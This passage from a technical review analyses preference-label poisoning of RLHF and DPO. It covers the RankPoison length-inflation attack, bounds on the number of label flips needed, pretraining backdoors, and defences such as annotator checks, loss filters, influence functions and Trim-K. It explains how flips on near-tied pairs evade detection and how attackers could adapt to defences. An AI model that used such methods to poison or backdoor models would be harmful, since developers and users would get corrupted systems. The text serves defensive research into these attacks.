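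Kusaka and colleagues measured only answer length, both in the main paper and in the appendix. They didn't test refusals or harmful answers, so their experiments don't show whether safety training survives RankPoison under DPO.

The results also don't show whether the attack with fewer flips preserves harmlessness as well as the original. RankPoison avoids pairs that differ widely in safety, but the method for reducing flips can choose any pairs, provided that the totals for every feature match those of the original attack. In theory, the effect on harmlessness should then be the same, but after rounding and full training, some of the unwanted effects might no longer cancel.

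### Lower limits for every choice of flips

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) gives a simpler limit for DPO with log-linear policies. It assumes that each answer's feature vector has a length of at most 1, so the vectors for two answers can differ by at most 2, and flipping one label can shift the gradient by at most $2\beta$.

Suppose that the attacker wants training to end at particular parameters $\theta^{\dagger}$, and let $g^{\dagger}$ be the gradient of the clean loss at that point. Training ends where the gradient of the poisoned loss is zero, so the shifts from the flips have to cancel $g^{\dagger}$. If the attacker will accept a remaining gradient of length $\varepsilon$, the number of flips $K$ must satisfy

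$$K \ge \frac{\lVert g^{\dagger}\rVert_2-\varepsilon}{2\beta}$$

With $\beta=0.1$, an exact attack on a target gradient $g^{\dagger}$ of length 100 requires at least 500 label flips. This minimum is proportional to the length of $g^{\dagger}$, which is zero when the target is the policy that clean training would produce and usually larger for policies further from it. Lowering $\beta$ does not necessarily protect the model, because it also tends to shrink $g^{\dagger}$.

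The true minimum can be far higher, because this limit can be reached only if every flip pushes straight towards the target. Yang, Xu and Lai prove a stricter limit that depends on the angles between the shifts. If $g^{\dagger}$ is 20 times as long as the largest shift from any single flip, 20 flips might be enough when all the shifts are parallel, but the attacker needs at least 400 when they are at right angles to one another. A dataset whose pairs differ in many unrelated ways is therefore harder to steer by flipping a few labels.

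Finding the best set of whole flips is hard because even deciding whether any set reaches the target is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. With a single feature, it is the subset-sum problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. Kusaka and colleagues avoid this difficulty by allowing fractional labels, but face it again when they round those labels to whole flips.

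An attacker may not need the best set of flips. One of Yang, Xu and Lai's methods repeatedly picks the flip whose shift lines up best with the remaining gap, then subtracts that shift from the gap. This is guaranteed to find the right flips if there are few of them and the shifts point in sufficiently different directions. On 50 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, it took about a ten-thousandth of a second to find the seven flips the researchers had used to construct the target. The test shows that a search can be quick when a solution exists, but the researchers chose the number of flips themselves, so it doesn't show how many a real attack would take.

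### A fixed share or a fixed number

Collecting more clean data makes an attack harder only if the necessary number of flips grows with the dataset. Yang, Xu and Lai's lower limit suggests that it does. The loss in their analysis is a sum over all pairs, so if the dataset doubles and the new pairs resemble the old ones, the gradient at a given target roughly doubles, and the minimum number of flips does too. The attacker must therefore alter about the same share of the dataset as before.

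Yang, Xu and Lai cite a similar result from Nika and colleagues (2025) for data injection, in which the number of poisoned pairs an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of ordinary text. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

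These findings may not conflict, because the attacks differ. A rare trigger phrase appears almost only in the poisoned documents, so adding clean text does little to teach the model to ignore it. But nearly all clean pairs differ in length, so they counteract an attack meant to lengthen every answer. If this reasoning is right, a constant number of poisoned pairs might be enough for a backdoor with an unusual trigger, while length inflation would require changing a roughly constant share of the labels.

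No published experiment appears to have tested whether a fixed number of flipped labels in preference pairs still works as the clean dataset grows. Such an experiment would preferably cover several model sizes. Wang and colleagues, Fu and colleagues, and Kusaka and colleagues all set the share of altered pairs instead. The closest evidence comes from Hillel and colleagues, who got a model to learn fake financial news with 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones. They taught one small model a specific claim, and they used ratings of single answers rather than flipped labels.

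The theory also simplifies how real models are trained. The exact results assume that the features are fixed, that the attacker knows them and can see every pair, and that training continues until the loss reaches its minimum. Developers train whole networks and usually stop after a few passes over the data. Neither paper's guarantees cover PPO training with a poisoned reward model, so they cannot explain why Wang and colleagues' attack failed at 1 percent and succeeded at 3 percent.

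The lower limits also apply to an attacker who wants one exact policy. An attacker who just wants longer answers would be satisfied with any of a huge number of policies that write more and still refuse dangerous requests. The relevant minimum is the fewest label changes that would produce any one of these policies, which could be well below the number needed to reproduce the particular model that RankPoison creates. Neither paper calculates this minimum.

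## Finding poisoned labels and training despite them

Wang and colleagues tried only one defence against RankPoison, and it made the model more harmful. Other researchers have since proposed better ones, though mostly for different attacks. A developer can check labels as they arrive, filter the dataset, change the training method, or examine the finished model.

### Checking the labels

A developer who sends prompts and answers to a contractor can check that the text comes back unchanged. This comparison stops most data injection, including added trigger phrases. It is worth doing because Pathmanathan and colleagues could make a model harmful by poisoning 0.5 percent of the data with a trigger phrase, but without one they had to flip about 25 percent of the labels, even when they chose the pairs carefully. RankPoison changes no text, however, so it can be detected only from the labels.

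The usual way to check a label is to ask a second annotator. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the two answers' true scores differ by 3, an honest second annotator contradicts a flipped label 95 percent of the time, and a majority vote of three new annotators restores the original label 99 percent of the time.

RankPoison avoids such pairs. On a pair with a gap of 0.2, a second annotator contradicts a flipped label 55 percent of the time and an unflipped one 45 percent of the time, so disagreement is almost no evidence of an attack. Three new annotators would restore the original label only 57 percent of the time.

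Relabelling can still weaken the attack even if it doesn't expose it. Honest annotators choosing between two nearly equal answers have little reason to favour the longer one, so their labels remove most of the bias towards longer answers. But collecting three new labels per pair would take three times as much work as labelling the original dataset.

Collecting three labels from the start and taking the majority gives less protection if one annotator is dishonest. That annotator decides the outcome whenever the other two disagree, which happens on 9 percent of pairs with a gap of 3 and half of pairs with a gap of 0.2. Majority voting also doesn't protect against someone who edits the dataset after the votes are combined, unless the developer keeps the individual votes.

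Developers can also compare annotators with one another. Suppose two annotators normally agree on 72.6 percent of pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues' labelers did. An annotator who flipped half of their labels at random would agree with colleagues only 50 percent of the time and would soon be noticed. If they instead flipped one label in twenty, all on pairs with a gap of about 0.2, their agreement would fall by only half a percentage point, which is about the sampling error on the 8,250 pairs that an annotator in a team of 40 would label. Honest annotators also differ systematically, as *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* notes, so a difference this small would not stand out.

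The direction of the annotator's choices is more revealing. The same flips would add five percentage points, about nine times the sampling error, to the share of pairs in which the annotator preferred the longer answer. If the team's average were known and close to half, about 800 labels would give an 80% chance of detecting this lean. However, an honest annotator who values thoroughness might favor longer answers just as much.

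RankPoison should also leave a more distinctive mark in the dataset as a whole. Among pairs with similar safety scores, it flips those in which the preferred answer is shorter by the most, so the longer answer then wins every such pair with a length gap above a certain size. A developer who plotted the longer answer's win rate against the length gap for all pairs with similar safety scores would see it jump to 100 percent. The jump would be less sharp in practice, because the developer's reward model would not score every pair as the attacker's did. An attacker could also hide it by not flipping some of the best candidates.

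These figures are calculated from the Bradley-Terry model and the design of RankPoison. There appears to be no published test of annotator checks against this attack. The checks for a bias towards longer responses also require the developer to already suspect that bias.

### Filtering out suspicious pairs

A filter removes pairs whose labels a trained model predicts poorly. Wang and colleagues dropped the 5 percent of training examples with the highest loss, the same number the attacker had flipped, and retrained on the rest.

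| Measure | Clean | RankPoison | RankPoison after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length (tokens) | 63.10 | 85.63 | 76.83 |
| Prompts with a longer answer than the clean model's | – | 73.10% | 65.31% |
| Harmfulness ratio | 7.41% | 9.90% | 11.96% |
| Mean score from the clean reward model | 2.54 | 2.69 | 2.36 |
| Test pairs where the reward model scores the safer answer higher | 69.92% | 68.95% | 69.93% |

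Filtering removed about 39 percent of the extra length but nearly doubled the increase in harmful answers. The reward model's accuracy returned to the clean level, so a developer who checked only that would have concluded that the filter had repaired the damage.

The likely reason is that high loss identifies the wrong pairs. The filter first removes pairs whose labels contradict a wide score gap. RankPoison tends to flip near-ties, whose loss stays moderate after the flip. Training on the poisoned data also trains the reward model to score longer answers higher, which further lowers the loss on the flipped pairs.

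Many of the pairs with the highest loss are probably correctly labeled but difficult. For example, the reward model might wrongly score an answer as safe because it opens like a refusal before giving dangerous instructions. The correct label on that pair has a high loss because the model has not yet learned the distinction. Dropping the pair removes the correction the model needs, which could explain the rise in harmful answers. Length may have fallen because RankPoison's filter is fairly loose, so some of the pairs it flipped had gaps wide enough to be caught.

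The experiment can't confirm this explanation. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the removed pairs had flipped labels, or what the same filter does to clean data. If filtering clean data also made the model more harmful, the damage would come from the filter and not from its interaction with the attack. A change of two percentage points between single training runs could also be due to chance.

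Pathmanathan and colleagues tested a wider range of filters, taken mostly from work on image classifiers. They used them against DPO attacks that made a model harmful when a trigger phrase appeared, with 5 percent of the data poisoned:

- A spectral filter looks for examples that stand out along the main direction of variation in the model's internal representations. The poisoned pairs did not separate from the clean ones in either of the last two layers of Mistral 7B.
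- A gradient filter groups examples by how they would change the model. On a Llama model, the only groups made up mostly of poisoned pairs contained between one and five examples, too few to matter.
- Removing the 10 percent of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poison, whether the attacker had chosen pairs at random, by gradient or by DPO score.
- Removing pairs with the lowest loss caught about 60 percent of those chosen by DPO score, but did poorly against the other two kinds.

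The low-loss result shows how easily a filter can target the wrong end of the loss range. A model may quickly learn poisoned pairs that share a trigger phrase, which would make their loss unusually low. Even the successful filtering left 40 percent of the poisoned pairs, or 2 percent of the original dataset, and Pathmanathan and colleagues had poisoned Llama 2 7B with only 0.5 percent.

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, the conference version of the work, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) conclude that their attacks can evade existing anomaly detection. This is reasonable for the filters they tried. They did not test length inflation without a trigger, but it is probably even harder to detect, because those pairs lack the shared phrase that could make them stand out.

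*SAFER* (2025) instead examines the reward model's internal activity to find the preference pairs that matter most for safety. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into many features, with only a few active at once. It describes earlier methods such as COBRA, fDPO and InfoRM as filtering by simple rules or by combining several models. A developer could recheck the pairs SAFER finds, but RankPoison's attacker wants to leave safety-critical pairs alone. An attacker could also use SAFER's findings to choose which pairs to flip.

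### Tracing a bias to individual labels

Influence functions are better suited to flips on close pairs because they measure what each label teaches. They estimate how giving a training pair slightly more weight would change the model's loss on a separate validation set:

$$I_i = -\,g_{\text{val}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on training pair $i$, $g_{\text{val}}$ is the gradient of the average validation loss, and $H$ is the curvature of the training loss. A positive $I_i$ means the pair makes the model worse on the validation set.

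Influence scores can catch flipped labels that a loss filter misses. If the validation set contains pairs in which a concise answer is better than a padded one, a flipped near-tie with a large length gap increases the loss on those pairs, because it pushes the reward model to favour longer answers. The flip therefore gets a high influence score even though its own training loss is ordinary.

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) tested this on biased labels. The researchers flipped labels in a preference dataset to simulate annotators who favoured long answers or sycophantic ones, trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B, and flagged every pair whose influence score exceeded a threshold. The method detected both biases better than every baseline, including the reward model's own confidence and the entropy of its predictions.

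This is the most promising detection result for length inflation, but the developer has to supply a validation set of unbiased examples designed for that bias. If the set contained only ordinary safety judgments, flips that barely affect safety would have little influence on it. The method also cannot distinguish an attacker's flipped label from the label of an annotator who sincerely preferred the longer answer, because both push the reward model in the same direction. Removing every flagged pair would therefore discard honest preferences too. The simulated flips represented biased annotators, not an attacker trying to avoid detection.

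### Training that tolerates wrong labels

A developer who can't find the flipped labels can try to make training less sensitive to them. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed a version of DPO in 2024 that corrects the loss for random mistakes. Let $z$ be the difference between the policy's implied scores for the answer marked as preferred and the other answer, $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$ the ordinary DPO loss, and $q$ the share of labels that the developer believes to be wrong. The corrected loss is

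$$\ell_q(z) = \frac{(1-q)\,\ell(z) - q\,\ell(-z)}{1-2q}$$

If each label has the same chance $q$ of being wrong, independently of the others, the expected value of the corrected loss equals the ordinary loss on the true label:

$$\frac{(1-q)\big[(1-q)\ell(z)-q\,\ell(-z)\big] + q\big[(1-q)\ell(-z)-q\,\ell(z)\big]}{1-2q} = \frac{(1-q)^2-q^2}{1-2q}\,\ell(z) = \ell(z)$$

The terms with $\ell(-z)$ cancel, so random mistakes make training noisier but do not bias it, and the developer doesn't need to know which labels are wrong.

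An attacker breaks the assumption by choosing the pairs. For a log-linear policy, one can calculate what remains after the correction. Let $\bar\delta$ be the average feature difference under the true labels over the whole dataset, $\bar\delta_A$ the average over the pairs the attacker flipped, and $\rho$ the share flipped. Compared with ordinary DPO on clean labels, the gradient shifts by

$$\frac{\beta}{1-2q}\big(\rho\,\bar\delta_A - q\,\bar\delta\big)$$

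When $q=\rho$, this is zero only if the flipped pairs resemble the whole dataset on average, and RankPoison's do not. Suppose the originally preferred answer is on average 100 tokens shorter in the flipped pairs but only 5 tokens shorter in the whole dataset. Flipping 5 percent of labels then pushes ordinary DPO towards longer answers by 5 units (leaving out the common factor $\beta$) and the corrected version by 5.3, so the defence slightly strengthens the attack. With 30 percent of labels flipped, the factor $1/(1-2q)$ multiplies any mismatch by 2.5.

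### Trimming the pairs that could do most damage

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents a defence against label flips chosen by an attacker. It uses the fixed gradient shift, $\beta\delta_i$ for pair $i$, that a flip causes in log-linear DPO. The length of that shift, $s_i = \beta\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2$, is the same whichever answer is marked as preferred. A developer can therefore calculate how much damage flipping each label could do without knowing whether it has been flipped.

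Their method, Trim-K, assumes that the attacker flipped at most $K$ of the $N$ labels. It removes the $K$ pairs with the largest $s_i$ and trains on the remaining set $G$:

$$\tilde F_G(\theta) = \frac{1}{N-K}\sum_{i\in G}\tilde\ell_i(\theta)$$

where $\tilde\ell_i$ is the DPO loss with the label as the developer received it. A softer version keeps all the pairs but gives those at the top of the ranking less weight. Neither tries to identify the pairs that the attacker flipped.

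The guarantee compares the gradient of this objective with the gradient of $F$, the ordinary DPO loss on the full clean dataset. For every choice of at most $K$ flips,

$$\big\lVert\nabla\tilde F_G(\theta)-\nabla F(\theta)\big\rVert_2 \;\le\; B_G + \frac{K\,s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}$$

Here $B_G$ is the largest error that trimming would cause if all the labels were correct, and $s_{(K+1)}$ is the largest score among the remaining pairs. If training stays in a region where the loss has curvature of at least $\mu$, the final parameters differ from those of clean training by at most the right-hand side divided by $\mu$. The average KL divergence between the two policies is at most half the squared distance between their parameters.

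This covers an attacker who knows the defence, which makes it stronger than any experimental result above. But it doesn't show that trimming helps. The developer can't calculate $B_G$ exactly without the clean labels, so Yang and colleagues also give a version that uses only the scores:

$$\frac{K\,s_{(K+1)}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}+\frac{K\,s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}$$

For undefended DPO, the same reasoning gives a limit of $\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}$, which is one of the terms in this expression. The defended model's limit is therefore never smaller than the undefended model's. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds do not rank methods or predict which will work best against a particular attack.

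The experiments show when trimming does help. They used small log-linear policies trained on 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with fixed text features from a separate model. Thirty percent of the labels were flipped, which the paper describes as a severe stress test. The table gives each policy's distance from the clean one, measured as the average KL divergence over 100 candidate answers per prompt. Two of the rows include a penalty for moving the parameters far from the reference policy.

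| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Flips with the largest $s_i$ | Flips aimed at a target policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with the correction for random mistakes | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with a penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with a penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

The correction for random mistakes did best against random flips and by far the worst against the targeted ones, even though the developer gave it the true share of wrong labels. Trim-K did very well when the attacker flipped the pairs that it removes, but it did worse than no defence against the targeted attack because only 42 percent of the flipped pairs were in the part it trimmed. Most of the improvement there came from the penalty, which reduced the distance from 0.289 to 0.130. Trimming reduced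 it only a little further.

An attack designed to evade the defence could be harder to stop. If all 48,000 flipped pairs fell just below the cut-off, trimming would remove 48,000 unflipped labels and keep every flipped one, raising the poisoned share from 30 to 43 percent. Yang and colleagues did not test such an attack.

The results at 5 percent, which are more relevant to RankPoison, are discouraging. In a smaller test with 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets, the targeted attack moved undefended DPO by 0.010 to 0.015 on a simpler version of the same measure. Trim-K with a penalty was 0.024 to 0.039 away from the clean policy, so the defence changed the policy more than the attack did. Trimming without the penalty made little difference on hh-rlhf and slightly increased the distance on the other two datasets.

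The developer must also guess $K$. If the true number of flips is higher than $K$, the guarantee no longer applies, and if it is lower, trimming discards more honest data than necessary. When the researchers chose $K$ by comparing policies with a clean policy, which a real developer would not have, only 15 of 36 choices were at least as large as the true number of flips.

It is also unclear how well the method would work on a full language model, where the effect of each flip changes during training and the theoretical guarantee doesn't apply. In a preliminary test with a tiny neural network on fixed features and 30 percent of labels flipped, the penalty lowered the distance from 0.213 to 0.141, and adding Trim-K lowered it to 0.115. Recalculating the scores every 500 steps lowered it to 0.106. None of the experiments measured answer length or harmfulness, so it is unknown whether the defence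 would stop RankPoison or preserve refusals.

### Correcting for length

A developer who suspects that the poisoning targets answer length can remove length's influence on the reward without finding the flipped labels. ODIN, a method that Chen, Zhu and colleagues published in 2024, gives the reward model two outputs whose sum is trained to fit the preference labels. Training also encourages one output to track answer length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. The developer then discards the length output and trains the policy on the other. In principle, this would remove much of what the reward model learned from RankPoison's flipped labels.

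A simpler remedy subtracts a penalty $\alpha\,\mathrm{len}(y)$ from the reward during PPO, where $\alpha$ is the penalty for each token. The developer can raise $\alpha$ until the average length returns to a chosen level. The same idea works in DPO. If the policy's objective includes the penalty, the derivation of the DPO loss gives

$$-\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)+\alpha[\mathrm{len}(y_w)-\mathrm{len}(y_l)]\big)$$

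When the preferred answer is longer, the extra term accounts for part of the preference, so training raises that answer's probability less. This applies to both flipped and honest labels.

Both remedies can have side effects. Short answers in harmlessness data are often safer, so making the reward independent of length may remove some of the evidence the model uses to recognise safe answers. Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty also reduced accuracy, and Fein and colleagues found signs of overcorrection in newer reward models. Developers should therefore measure safety and accuracy again after correcting for length.

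No published work appears to test ODIN or a length penalty against RankPoison. Either would probably limit the growth in length, but might not undo the increase in harmful answers that came with it. Neither would prevent poisoning that teaches an exclamatory tone or a favourable opinion of a company, so an attacker who knew about the correction could choose another behaviour.

### Comparing the new model with an older one

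A check on the finished model can cover many more behaviours. The developer gives the new and previous versions the same prompts and uses a program or another model to measure features such as length, punctuation, refusals, names of companies and politicians, expressions of certainty, and recommendations. A language model can also read samples from both versions and suggest differences, which the developer then tests on new prompts. This reduces the need to guess the attacker's aim.

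A tester can track many behaviours without a huge test. Suppose an attack raises the share of answers that mention a certain company from 1 to 5 percent. If each model is given a separate sample of prompts, a tester who measured only that behaviour would need about 280 prompts per model for a four-in-five chance of detecting the change. A tester who tracked 100 behaviours, and tightened the criterion to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, would need about 670 per model for the same chance.

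The results are harder to interpret because every new version differs from the last in many intended ways, so a significant difference isn't evidence of poisoning. The comparison may also miss poisoning if the previous version was trained on the same poisoned source, or if the attacker spread the change over several releases. A developer should therefore keep an older baseline as well as the latest release.

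To find where a change came from, the developer could train smaller models, each without the labels from one contractor or group of annotators. If answers stop getting longer when one source is left out, its labels are worth inspecting. This requires an extra training run for each source, and an attacker who altered the combined dataset would affect every run. The comparison would also miss a backdoor unless the test prompts happened to contain the trigger.

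### Attackers who adapt

No published experiment appears to have tested any of these defences against an attacker who knew about it and changed the preference attack to evade it. Wang and colleagues ran RankPoison unchanged against their loss filter, and Pathmanathan and colleagues also left their DPO attacks unchanged when testing defences. Trim-K's guarantee covers attackers who adapt, but only for log-linear policies, and its limit may be too loose to be useful.

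Adapting would often make the attacker's task harder. An attacker who avoids the most conspicuous pairs has to flip pairs with smaller length gaps, and one who spreads the flips among more annotators needs more accomplices or accounts. A defence could also succeed without catching every flip. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, RankPoison worked with 3 percent of the labels flipped and failed with 1 percent, so if 5 percent were flipped, removing four in five of the flips might be enough, provided that the defence did not itself damage safety.
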